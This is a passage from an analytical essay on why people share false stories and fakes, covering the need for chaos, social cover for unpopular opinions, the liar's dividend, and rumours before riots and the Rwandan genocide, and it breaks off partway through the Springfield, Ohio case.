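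The surveys also provide some evidence for the rival explanation, that people share rumours because they believe them. People with a greater need for chaos were more likely to believe the rumours, by about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation, so belief could account for much of their greater willingness to share. In a survey of 3,336 Americans, the political scientist Christina Farhart and her colleagues tested whether people share conspiracy theories because they believe them, want to raise the alarm or have a need for chaos. Belief was the strongest predictor of sharing, according to ScienceAlert. The need for chaos also predicted sharing, but party and ideology did not reliably do so, according to PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023).

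Petersen and colleagues also guarded against respondents who agree with whatever a survey asks. They reversed some of the statements in one version of the scale, and in one survey they asked people whether each rumour was false and whether they would never share it. The link between the need for chaos and sharing rumours remained. But all the data are self-reported, and people who enjoy shocking others may choose their survey answers to shock.

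The surveys also revealed a motive unrelated to chaos. Supporters of a party sometimes share a false rumour about their own side to show what ridiculous things their opponents post. They share it because they know it is false. A count of shares would include these posts along with those of believers.

### Falsehoods that seem forgivable

People might be more willing to share a falsehood if they thought it was a minor offence. In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), the psychologist Daniel Effron tested what makes people lenient about falsehoods, using three experiments with 2,783 Americans. Participants read political claims and learned that they were false. One was that Trump's inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Obama's. Another, which appealed to Trump's opponents, was that he had removed a bust of Martin Luther King from the Oval Office.

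Effron asked some participants to imagine how each claim could have been true if things had been different. For example, the crowd might have been bigger in better weather, and Trump might have removed the bust if he could have got away with it. Imagining this led both supporters and opponents of Trump to think it less unethical to tell the falsehood, mainly when it suited their politics. The effect did not depend on how true people thought the claim was, and almost everyone accepted that it was false.

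This is strong evidence that people can excuse a falsehood without believing it. But they may still have needed to believe something else. Someone who excuses the story about the bust because Trump "would have done it" no longer claims that he did it, but still believes he is the kind of person who would. That belief may make the story seem worth telling.

Voters make similar excuses for politicians. In *When Truth Trumps Facts* (2024), Kim and colleagues surveyed Americans at intervals between 2018 and 2023 about false statements by politicians from both parties. Some Trump voters recognised that his claim of a stolen election was not based on objective evidence, but still defended it because they thought it expressed a more important truth about the political system. Some Biden voters did the same for the false claim that people vaccinated against COVID-19 cannot spread the disease. Amy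 Kremer defended the puppy picture in the same way, calling it "emblematic" of real suffering.

Effron and Medha Raj came closer to testing whether people share falsehoods, rather than just excuse them, in *Misinformation and Morality* (2019), which reports experiments with a total of 2,587 people. Participants thought it less unethical to publish or share a false headline they had already seen, even once, than one they were seeing for the first time. This was true even when the headline was labeled as false and participants disbelieved it. They were also more likely to share repeated headlines in an experimental setting. Effron and Raj suggest that repetition may make a headline feel true to people who know it isn't. If so, something like belief may be affecting what these people do, even though they don't believe the headline by the usual test of what they say when asked.

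### Falsehoods as a way to coordinate

In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (2020), Petersen, Osmundsen and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby propose a more ambitious theory of why people spread falsehoods. Humans have often had to compete in groups, and a group that acts together usually beats one that does not. The three researchers argue that evolution may therefore have given people a motive to spread whatever information helps their group to act, whether or not it is true. They think such information can mobilise members against a rival, get everyone to pay attention to the same thing at once, and show that the person sharing it is committed to the group.

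A falsehood can sometimes serve these purposes better than the truth, because its author can make the rival as threatening or ridiculous as she likes. But the theory is a set of hypotheses about how the mind evolved, and Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby do not claim to have proved it.

To see how a fake could help people to coordinate when nobody believes it, imagine ten tenants who all dislike their landlord and are each considering a rent strike. If all ten take part, the landlord will give in and each tenant will gain £300. If anyone stays out, the strike will fail and those who took part will each lose £600. A tenant who stays out gains and loses nothing. If a tenant thinks that the other nine will all join with probability p, then joining is worth

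300p − 600(1 − p)

to her, which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. Each tenant is angry but does not know how the others feel, so she puts p at a half and pays her rent.

Suppose someone slips a leaflet about the landlord's faults under every door. Each tenant now has more reason to be angry, but she doesn't know whether her neighbours have read the leaflet or agree with it. Then one tenant sends the building's group chat an AI image of the landlord bathing in banknotes. Nobody thinks it is a photograph, but all ten reply with angry jokes that the others can see. Their anger is now what philosophers and economists call *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If this raises each tenant's estimate of p above two-thirds, the strike goes ahead.

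The image helped the tenants coordinate a strike without anyone believing it, although each tenant had to believe that the others would join. So coordination requires a belief about other people, and that belief may be true, as it was here. A critic could reply that a real photograph of mould would have worked at least as well and given the tenants another reason to strike. The tenants might also have misread the chat, since people who enjoy a joke about their landlord will not necessarily risk eviction.

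Under the theory, the reply to the first objection is that a falsehood signals commitment better than a truth does. Almost anyone would share a true and popular story, so sharing one says little about her loyalty. Sharing an absurd story makes her look foolish or dishonest to outsiders. Suppose this does harm L to a loyal member and a larger harm H to a half-hearted member, who still wants outsiders to respect her. If being accepted by the group is worth B, and L < B < H, then only the loyal member will share the story, and the rest of the group can safely trust her. This works only if outsiders see that the story is false. If everyone believed it, sharing it would do neither member any harm, so the group could not tell them apart.

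The theory therefore predicts that people will be especially keen to share obvious falsehoods when their own side is watching. Marie and Petersen's two experiments do not support this prediction. In both, a friendly audience increased the sharing of true stories more than false ones. In the second, it had the smallest effect on false stories that attacked the other party, which should have been the best signals. The test is not decisive, because the imagined group included no outsiders who might disapprove. But people who share such stories don't often say that they want to mobilise anyone. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby could reply that an evolved motive need not be conscious, which may be correct but makes the theory harder to test. There is currently better evidence that hostile rumours often come before riots than that people spread them because they help a group to coordinate.

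The philosopher Megan Hyska reaches a similar view of propaganda without relying on evolution. In *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency* (2021), she argues that propaganda typically works by creating or destroying a group's ability to act together, and that people can respond to it rationally. For example, a government's display of power is evidence that resistance would be risky. By this account, a flood of obviously artificial images praising a candidate could be evidence of how many people support him, or at least of how many want to appear to support him.

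Hyska's later work, *The Politics of Past and Future*, suggests that synthetic media can harm people who want to mobilise others with real images. A photograph lets a speaker show her audience what she could otherwise only describe. If the audience knows that anyone can generate a convincing image, it has to take her word for what the photograph shows. Organisers whom the public already distrusts would presumably lose the most, since they most need to show what happened. This harm does depend on belief, because it consists in people failing to believe something true.

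### The cost to reputation

Most people share very few false stories, which would be surprising if sharing them impressed their friends. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier offer an explanation in *Why do so few people share fake news? It hurts their reputation* (2020), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,656 participants. Sharing one false story among several true ones reduced people's trust in a source by more than sharing one true story among several false ones increased it. This happened even when the false story suited their politics. Most participants also said they would have to be paid to share false news, particularly if their reputation was at stake.

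These results are a serious problem for the idea that people share obvious falsehoods to win approval. If a Democrat thinks less of another Democrat for sharing a false story about Republicans, sharing it is a poor way to impress her. The results also suggest that people who share false news under their own names usually expect others to find it credible.

However, Altay and colleagues measured whether people trusted a source to be accurate, not whether they would want the sharer as a friend or ally. In a study of Twitter in 2020, which Marie and Petersen cite, Lawson, Anand and Kakkar found that users who reshared extremely partisan posts from like-minded followers kept their social connections better than those who did not. People who stopped resharing may already have been drifting away from the group, so the study does not show that they lost friends because they stopped. But a person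 could lose some credibility and keep her friends, and might think that worthwhile if she rarely needs anyone to believe her about the news.

The penalty also depends on whether the audience thinks the sharer meant the story as fact. Walz mentioned the couch and let the crowd laugh, without saying that Vance had done anything with one, so even people who knew the story was invented had little reason to think Walz a less reliable source. Posting an openly artificial image of a politician may likewise do almost no harm to the poster's reputation, even if sharing the same image as a genuine photograph would damage it.

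## How a doubtful item gives people an excuse

Sharing a false story can harm a person's reputation, but so can voicing an unpopular opinion. Someone who holds such an opinion may therefore welcome a story that seems to explain why she holds it, because the story gives her social cover whether or not she believes it. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of this behavior and tests it in a series of experiments.

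The main example is a Democrat who opposes "defunding the police", which would move money from police departments to other services. She expects other Democrats to think she is racist if she says so. Then a study finds that defunding the police would increase violent crime. She can now cite the study when she states her opinion. Her opinion may not have changed, but other Democrats can no longer tell whether she is prejudiced or has simply read the research.

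### When it pays to speak

In the theory, a person decides whether to support some change in public. Speaking gives her a benefit B, the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, and has a social cost S. Silence is worth zero, so she speaks if B is greater than S, where

B = β(E(w) + t)

S = γ(E(t given speech) − average t)

In the first formula, w is how much good the change would do, E(w) is her estimate of w from the evidence she has, and t is her personal taste for the change, apart from its merits. The audience stigmatises people with a high t because such people may want the change out of hostility to some group. β measures how much she values expressing herself.

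In the second formula, E(t given speech) is the audience's estimate of t for someone who has spoken, and average t is the average for everyone. γ is larger the more she cares what the audience thinks. Speaking therefore hurts her only if it makes her seem more extreme than the average person.

A persuasive reason raises E(w), and so the speaker's benefit from speaking. If the audience knows she has seen the reason, it also lowers the cost S. Some people with an ordinary t will now speak because the evidence convinced them, and the audience cannot tell them apart from the prejudiced, so its estimate of any speaker's t falls. The lower cost then leads more moderate people to speak, which lowers the estimate further. The cost does not fall if she keeps the reason to herself, because the audience will judge her as it did before.

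This example uses invented numbers to show how more people can speak even though nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose 100 people live near a hostel for asylum seekers, and each can sign a public petition to close it. Ten are hostile to foreigners (t = 10), ten are slightly uneasy about them (t = 2), and 80 would rather keep the hostel (t = −1.5), so the average t is zero. They all think closing it would do society neither good nor harm, so E(w) = 0. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.8.

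At first, the neighbours assume that anyone who signs is hostile, so signing costs 0.8 × 10 = 8. The hostile residents sign because they gain 10, but the uneasy ones don't because they would gain only 2. Acting together wouldn't help the uneasy residents, because even if all ten signed, the average signer's t would be 6 and the cost 4.8.

Then a newspaper reports that burglaries increase near such hostels. The report changes nobody's mind, but the neighbours assume that it has persuaded 40 of the 80 to sign. They now expect the average signer's t to be

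(10 × 10 + 10 × 2 − 40 × 1.5) / 60 = 1

and the cost of signing falls to 0.8. The ten uneasy residents sign, and the petition has 20 signatures instead of 10.

The neighbours in this example are wrong about the 40. Bursztyn and colleagues assume that audiences do not make systematic mistakes of this kind, so in their version a reason gives cover only if it changes some people's minds. They show that a reason can give cover even if it puts off as many people as it persuades, because any given speaker could be one of those it persuaded.

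### Before or after

A good argument might lead people to speak because it changes their minds, or because they hope it will change other people's. The researchers had to rule out both to measure how much an argument helps as an excuse. In October 2021, and again a year later, they asked Democrats and some independents to log in to a survey with their Twitter accounts. Participants read a *Washington Post* article by the Princeton criminologist Patrick Sharkey, who argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. The researchers then invited them to join a campaign against defunding the police and continued only with the 1,058 who joined, so everyone left had read the same article and privately agreed with the campaign.

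The researchers showed participants the article a second time, then asked whether they would post a tweet from their own accounts announcing that they had joined the campaign and linking to the article. In one version of the tweet, they had seen the article before joining, and in the other, after joining. Both were true, since everyone saw it twice. But someone reading the "after" version would conclude that the article could not be why the participant had joined. Participants were 11 percentage points more willing to post the "before" version.

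The researchers never posted the tweets. They had told participants that the tweets would go out once the survey had reached every county in the United States, and then deliberately recruited fewer people than there are counties.

A similar experiment in March 2021 involved 508 Republicans and independents who had joined a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants immediately. Their reason was a 30-second Fox News clip in which the presenter Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit more violent crime than citizens. The "before" version raised willingness to post by 17 points.

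Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether cover protects people. They showed the tweets to about 2,100 other Democrats and independents, each of whom judged one person who had agreed to post one. The judges guessed whether this person had also approved a donation, which went to the civil rights organisation NAACP for the policing tweet and to a fund for migrant children for the deportation tweet. They then decided whether to deny the person a $1 bonus, at no cost to themselves.

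| | "After" version (no cover) | "Before" version (cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals willing to post against defunding the police | 55% | 66% |
| Judges who thought the poster donated to the NAACP | 27% | 35% |
| Judges who denied the poster a bonus | 47% | 40% |
| Conservatives willing to post in favour of deportation | 47% | 64% |
| Judges who thought the poster donated to the children's fund | 9% | 13% |
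| Judges who denied the poster a bonus | 80% | 74% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but about three-quarters of judges still punished the conservatives who had an excuse.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two causes that few people would be embarrassed to support, saving the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time. They found no significant difference between the versions, which suggests that people had not simply found the "after" wording odd. People also expected the two versions to be about equally persuasive, guessing that the "before" version would persuade 27 per cent of their followers and the "after" version 25 per cent. When the researchers asked a further 402 Democrats to explain their choice of tweet in their own words, 25 per cent of those offered the "before" version mentioned that it showed why they had joined, compared with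 15 per cent of those offered the "after" version. One respondent worried about being "publicly shamed" without that context.

The main experiments included only people willing to connect their Twitter accounts to a survey and join a campaign. But when the researchers dropped the Twitter login and asked people hypothetically whether they would post the policing tweet, the difference was again 11 points.

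### What onlookers have to believe

For a reason to give a speaker an excuse, onlookers must think it could have convinced her, though they need not find it convincing themselves. This follows from the theory, because a reason that persuades nobody leaves the audience with only one explanation for what she said.

The direct evidence that an excuse must look credible is suggestive but weak. In one experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues removed the words "Princeton professor" and "strong scientific evidence" from some of the policing tweets. With this weaker wording, cover raised people's hypothetical willingness to post by 5 points, compared with 11 for the original wording. It reduced the proportion of judges who denied a bonus by about 2 points, compared with 7. Neither of the smaller effects was statistically significant, but the differences between the two wordings weren't either, so the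 experiments do not establish that credibility matters. Both versions linked to the same article, which displayed Sharkey's credentials prominently. If the difference is real, most judges probably did not open the link, and a reason may only have to look good at first glance.

An earlier working paper by some of the same researchers, *Disguising Prejudice* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the case of a fake because it involved a reason that the audience had grounds to doubt. In the experiment, 3,047 Democrats read about a study claiming that undocumented immigrants in Arizona were much more likely than other residents to be convicted of crimes. The researchers also told them that critics had found errors and said these invalidated the results. Each participant then judged someone who had approved a $1 donation to Fund the Wall, a group raising money for a wall on the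 Mexican border. Some participants learned that the donor had known about the study when deciding, and others that the donor had not.

Participants judged donors who had known about the study to be less intolerant, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and more gullible, by 0.32. When explaining the donation in their own words, 17 per cent of participants used a word such as "racist" if the donor had no excuse. The share was 7 percentage points lower if the donor had known about the study. In a separate experiment, Democrats were more willing to give a dollar to a gullible person than to an intolerant one. A doubtful reason can therefore protect someone by making them look gullible, provided that their audience minds gullibility less than prejudice.

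The working paper also includes the nearest real equivalent to the petition example. The researchers asked 3,728 Republicans and independents whether they would approve a donation to Fund the Wall, and told them that their decisions would later appear on a public website. About 49 per cent of the participants who had never heard of the Arizona study approved the donation. Learning about the study made almost no difference if visitors to the website would think the donor hadn't known about it, but approval rose by 6.3 percentage points if visitors would know the donor had seen it. The study seems to have persuaded hardly anyone, but it gave people an excuse to approve the donation.

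Bursztyn and colleagues offer two explanations for why the excuse worked so well. Donors may have overestimated how many people would think the study had convinced them. Or they may have expected an audience to give them the benefit of the doubt if there was any real chance that they were not prejudiced. How much belief a pretext needs depends on which explanation is right. In the petition example, the uneasy residents will sign only if their neighbours think the newspaper report persuaded roughly a quarter of the 80. But if the neighbours give everyone the benefit of the doubt, a few believers could be enough.

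People have more cause to examine a stranger's reason when they are judging her politics than when she is asking for a small favour. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found in 1978 that people waiting to use a photocopier were more likely to let someone go first if she gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". That might suggest that a reason need not be plausible at all, but the person asking had no need to show that she wasn't a bigot.

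The source of a reason matters as well as its content. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, the researchers on policing and deportation warn that citing an obscure or discredited source may backfire. If only the ten hostile residents in the petition example read a certain website, anyone who cites it reveals to her neighbours that her t is 10, which is at least as bad as giving no reason. A claim that a famous politician has repeated gives better cover, because everyone has heard it and quoting it does not reveal what one reads. This may explain why people who want to discredit an opinion often attack its supporters' sources. However, the researchers have not shown that bad sources backfire as they predict. In their experiments, weaker wording reduced the benefit of cover but did not reverse it.

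A pretext of this kind therefore works only if listeners think the speaker might have believed it, even if she and all of them think it is false. A critic who holds that harm always depends on belief can reasonably reply that the listeners' view of the speaker is itself a belief, and that it will not last if the story never persuades anyone. Onlookers should eventually stop accepting a story as an excuse if they often hear it cited but never meet anyone who believes it. The excuse is credible because some people do believe the story, even if they are few and are strangers to both the speaker and her audience.

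### From articles to fakes

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that false news gives cover in the same way, and that a story that could plausibly persuade a small group may change what a much larger group is willing to say. They did not test this. Participants in their experiments cited a real article by a real professor, or a real television clip, so the claim that a deepfake would have the same effect is an inference. *Posting and Reposting* reports four studies on whether reposting a false item leaves a person more room for denial than posting it herself. Those studies concern how people pass an item on, not whether a fake can excuse a prejudiced opinion.

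If the inference is right, a fake gives people an excuse only while an honest person could believe it. Before the community note appeared under the puppy picture, anyone who had shared it could claim an honest mistake. After the note, Amy Kremer could no longer plausibly say she thought the photograph was real, and she did not try to. Labels and warnings might therefore reduce sharing by removing the excuse, even among people who already know an item is fake. A picture that nobody could mistake for a photograph, such as the landlord bathing in banknotes, does not offer this excuse, although whoever posts it can still claim to be joking.

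The puppy picture also shows when people don't need an excuse for their opinions. Republicans could criticise the Biden administration's response to the hurricane in front of other Republicans without embarrassment, much as the participants in the rainforest experiment could support the rainforest. Few of Kremer's followers would have objected to her opinion, so if Kremer needed an excuse, it was for having shared a fake. A fake is likely to be more useful as an excuse to someone whose opinion would otherwise shock their audience. For example, a man who already wanted immigrants deported, and whose colleagues would disapprove of his saying so, might post a faked video of immigrants attacking a passer-by.

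Fakes could be more useful as excuses for people who are thought to be gullible. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that if a political group is thought to fall easily for false news, its members can cite a wider range of reasons and still seem sincere. A crude fake might then excuse someone whom the audience expects to show little judgement, but count against a journalist who shares the same clip. Whether a fake works as an excuse would therefore depend on what onlookers think of the sharer as well as on the quality of the video.

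The same reasoning may apply when people cite a fake to justify a riot or an arrest, although a mob or government that does not fear disapproval needs an excuse less.

### Dismissing real footage as fake

People can also use the existence of fakes as an excuse to ignore real evidence. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings in which he insulted women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a denial the *liar's dividend*.

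Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by calling a real scandal false. They ran five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 Americans in total. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see either no reply or a reply the researchers had written for the politician. In one reply, the politician said the story was false and that it is hard to know what to believe these days. In another, he blamed his opponents for spreading it. Participants rated whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him.

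When participants had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty increased support for the politician by an average of 0.17 of a standard deviation across four experiments, and the attack on opponents increased it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when he claimed that the story was false. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards him.

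The replies were much less effective against video. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript of it. In three of four comparisons, calling the clip a deepfake did not significantly increase support. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which increased support by 0.14 of a standard deviation. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, and a national election had just taken place, but the researchers could not tell whether either explained the change.

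This pattern fits the plausibility condition. Anyone can invent a quotation, so a politician can believably dispute a written report, but most people in 2021 probably thought a convincing video was hard to fake. The wording of the replies may also have contributed. The politicians in the text condition only denied that the report was true, whereas those in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a stronger and perhaps less credible claim.

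It is less clear whether the politicians gained support because people believed them. In the earlier experiments, the replies increased support without significantly changing how many people said they believed the story. Perhaps some participants wanted to forgive the politician and welcomed a reason, or thought better of him for fighting back. But they may have found the question ambiguous, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the claim that it was fake. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Among participants who saw no reply, 44 per cent believed he had, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw one reply and 35 per cent of those who saw the other. So at least some of the added support probably comes from people who were deceived about a true event.

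It is also uncertain whether fakes are responsible for the dividend. In another of the experiments, with 2,996 participants, claiming that a written story was misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial of the kind politicians have always used. This could mean that talk of fakes adds little to an ordinary lie, or that fakes have made ordinary lies easier to believe too.

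A more recent experiment found a large liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher than those who read the apology.

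This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the accusation, so some of the 1.2 points may be damage from the apology. The German participants also knew nothing about the politicians and had probably not seen the clips before, so they had little else to go on. They took part in early 2024, when realistic deepfakes were more familiar than in 2021 or 2022. Video generators have improved since, which should make the excuse more plausible for any recording.

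Grohmann and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought someone had manipulated the video. Those who had read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think so, but this accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points, or about a sixth. Taken at face value, most of the benefit did not depend on people believing the video was fake. But the calculation is exploratory and cannot separate the effect of an excuse from the effect of not confessing. It would be more informative to compare the deepfake claim with both silence and a plain denial in an experiment that measured belief in each condition.

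People can use a doubtful item as an excuse without lying. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, is about people who reject true material because they think it is a deepfake. They may be making an honest mistake, or they may find it convenient to doubt a recording that embarrasses their side. In the second case, they are like Kremer's critics in that they have to judge whether a recording is real and would prefer one answer, but they prefer the opposite answer.

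### Excuses for oneself

People may want an excuse even when nobody is watching. Economists use the term *moral wiggle room* for circumstances that let people act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a series of laboratory experiments in which people used flimsy excuses for selfish choices, even though the choices were usually private. A common explanation is that people judge their own character by their behaviour, much as an onlooker would, and an excuse makes that judgement less clear. Some people deliberately avoid information for this reason. The experiments on social cover cannot measure such private excuses, because all the participants had read the same article and already agreed with the cause.

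A man might enjoy a humiliating video of a politician he dislikes but suspect that it is fake. He would feel bad about sharing it if he knew it was fake, so he doesn't check. He can share it without believing it is real, as long as he avoids concluding that it is fake. In an experiment that asked him about accuracy first, he might decide not to share it, and the researchers would count him as someone who had merely failed to pay attention.

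## Fakes and rumours as grounds for violence and state action

Rumours of aggression by the future victims were "nearly universal" before deadly ethnic riots, according to *Lethal Ethnic Riots*, a United States Institute of Peace report on a 2002 talk by the political scientist Donald Horowitz. He studied 150 episodes of ethnic violence in some 50 countries, along with about 50 control cases where a riot might have happened but did not. The rumours were often false. People in Sri Lanka heard that a Tamil army was marching south, and people in northern Nigeria heard that an Igbo army was marching north, but no army was coming. The rumour often described the kind of attack that the crowd was about to carry out.

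Horowitz argues that deadly riots occur when two groups are hostile, an event enrages one of them, and its members believe that killing is justified and carries little risk. Rumours help supply the justification. Rioters see their violence as self-defence, war, or a punishment that the government has failed to carry out.

Horowitz thinks that rioters sincerely exaggerate the danger they are in. But they are also good at judging risk. They attack in large crowds, close to home, when the police are absent, and he knew of no riot in which more rioters died than people they targeted. We might expect people who feared an approaching army to prepare for it instead of hunting down unarmed neighbours. This is some reason to doubt that all the rioters believed the rumours, though a person can badly misjudge a distant threat and still know that the street outside is safe.

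### Cause or symptom

Nearly every riot could follow a rumour even if rumours had no effect. If false stories circulate in nine out of ten tense towns and don't affect whether people riot, about nine out of ten riots in those towns will still follow a false story. Terry Ann Knopf, who wrote a book on rumours and race riots in the United States, told CityLab (2015) that rumours are "not really a cause of racial violence" but a symptom of its underlying causes, which include poverty and police brutality.

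The Watts riot of 1965 in Los Angeles shows why she might think so. A rumour spread that police had beaten the pregnant girlfriend of Marquette Fry, a Black man whom a white patrolman had arrested for drunk driving. It probably began when police arrested an unrelated woman in a smock that looked like maternity clothes. But police really had beaten Fry and others, and onlookers had already thrown bottles and rocks. People believed the rumour because it resembled what they had seen the police do. On the other hand, a 1960s government report concluded that rumours had helped to incite 65 per cent of the period's race riots.

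According to Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski's *Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence* (2009), most scholars believe that rumours spark ethnic violence. The paper's computer simulations suggest that rumours last longest when a group's leaders hold extreme views and talk to their followers often. But the simulations model only how rumours survive, so they cannot show that rumours cause riots. MediaWell's review *Why We Fight for Fractured Truths* (2025) finds that studies still differ on whether misinformation causes political violence directly or amplifies existing tensions.

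After Hindu militants destroyed a mosque in Ayodhya in 1992, riots broke out in some Indian cities while others stayed peaceful. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared three riot-prone cities with three calmer ones that had similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims. The best predictor of peace was whether Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same trade unions, parties and professional associations. In Ahmedabad, where such organisations had declined, 633 people died in 1969 after a rumour that a Muslim had killed a cow.

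This shows that a rumour alone is not enough to start a riot, though rumours may still contribute to one. The associations kept the peace partly by stopping rumours, which would have achieved little if rumours made no difference. Horowitz also pointed out that two of the calmer cities had other divisions, such as between Sunni and Shia Muslims, which may have made Hindu-Muslim conflict less likely.

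A rumour can be both a symptom of hostility and a cause of violence. People may want to attack their neighbours for years without doing it, so showing that they already wanted to does not settle whether a false report mattered. A more useful question is whether the act would have happened without the report, at the same time and with the same support. If so, the report was only a pretext, but if a riot would have come a year later or drawn 50 people instead of 500, the report caused some of the harm.

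This test is separate from the question of belief. A crowd that sincerely believes a rumour might have attacked that night anyway. A crowd that doubts the rumour might still need it in order to act, either because it shows each member that the others are angry too or because it gives them an excuse to offer the police afterwards.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 comes close to allowing a comparison that is rarely possible, between the same town with and without a false report. Militias, soldiers and civilians from the Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and claimed that Hutus had to strike first to defend themselves.

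RTLM's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected the most support, so simply comparing villages that could and could not receive the station would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get round this. A hill between a village and the transmitter can block the signal, and which villages have one in the way is more or less a matter of luck. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude, unevenness of the land and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were unrelated to population density or to distance from roads and towns, as would be expected if they were random.

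He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 432,000 for individual violence. In simplified form, his model is

log(h) = βr + other factors

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village that could receive RTLM. His estimates of β were around 0.5, so a village with full reception had roughly 65 per cent more perpetrators than one with none (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). Few villages had anything like full reception. The average was about 19 per cent, which by the same formula would raise the number of perpetrators by about 10 per cent.

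Militia violence also increased in villages whose neighbours could hear the station. Including this effect, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, or 10 per cent of the total. Reception of the much less extreme government station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect. This suggests that RTLM's effect came from its content rather than from radio reception itself.

Danning (2018), who worked for a free-speech organisation, argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in each other's houses, and may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning also cites a study that compared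 whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. He tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model could tell which of two villages had more perpetrators. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time with radio reception included and 64.5 per cent without it.

These objections weaken the estimate less than they might seem to. If people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the difference between villages should shrink, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. This might not hold if the error followed the terrain, for instance because families in some areas had settled in valleys with poor reception, as Danning suggests is possible. Comparing whole communes brings back the problem of where the founders put the transmitters. The prediction test is more troubling, but a factor that caused a tenth of the violence may be a poor predictor of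 which villages had more, especially when most had almost no reception. The figure of 51,000 is uncertain, but the study is still good evidence that the broadcasts increased the killing.

Interviews with perpetrators suggest that most would have taken part without the radio. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* summarises a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. About 85 per cent of those asked said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Convicted killers have reasons to lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, and few used it. Straus also found that the most inflammatory of the surviving broadcasts came mainly after mid-May, when most of the killing was over.

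### Persuasion, coordination or permission

The broadcasts could have increased the killing in three ways, each of which required listeners to believe something different.

RTLM may have persuaded people that the Tutsi were planning to attack them. This usual account of propaganda requires listeners to believe a falsehood. Yanagizawa-Drott found suggestive evidence that the broadcasts had more effect where fewer people could read. That fits persuasion, since these listeners had fewer other sources of news.

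The station may also have helped killers coordinate, as the theory that falsehoods mobilise groups predicts. Militia violence rose sharply only once a large share of a village had reception, which fits this explanation, though the estimates are imprecise. Some perpetrators Straus described said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities, and he concludes that radio helped coordinate local elites.

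Finally, RTLM gave people permission to kill by making clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. It also threatened Hutus who refused to join in. A listener could think every story about Tutsi plots was invented and still learn that he could kill his neighbour and keep the roof from the neighbour's house. He only had to believe that the government would not punish him, which was true.

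Yanagizawa-Drott cannot say how much each of these contributed. The difference matters for fakes because a correction can undo persuasion but may leave the permission in place. Someone who posts a fake anonymously cannot promise anyone protection from the police, but if a president posts the same fake, his supporters may reasonably conclude that he will not mind what they do about it, even if they can see it is fake.

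### Springfield, Ohio

AI images played a part in a more recent case, in which dozens of bomb threats followed a rumour about Haitian immigrants. Between 12,000 and 15,000 immigrants had settled in Springfield, a small city in Ohio, most of them legally. In the summer of 2024 a resident wrote in a Facebook group that Haitians had killed a cat belonging to her neighbour's daughter's friend. The neighbour later said she had no proof and did not know the cat's owner, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Woman who posted viral Springfield cat-eating claims*. She had heard the story from a friend, who had heard it from someone else.

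Chang (2024), in *Timeline of unsubstantiated claims about Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio*, sets out what happened next:

- *5 to 8 September.* A screenshot of the Facebook post spread on X, where an account with 2.9 million followers and the activist Charlie Kirk repeated the claim.
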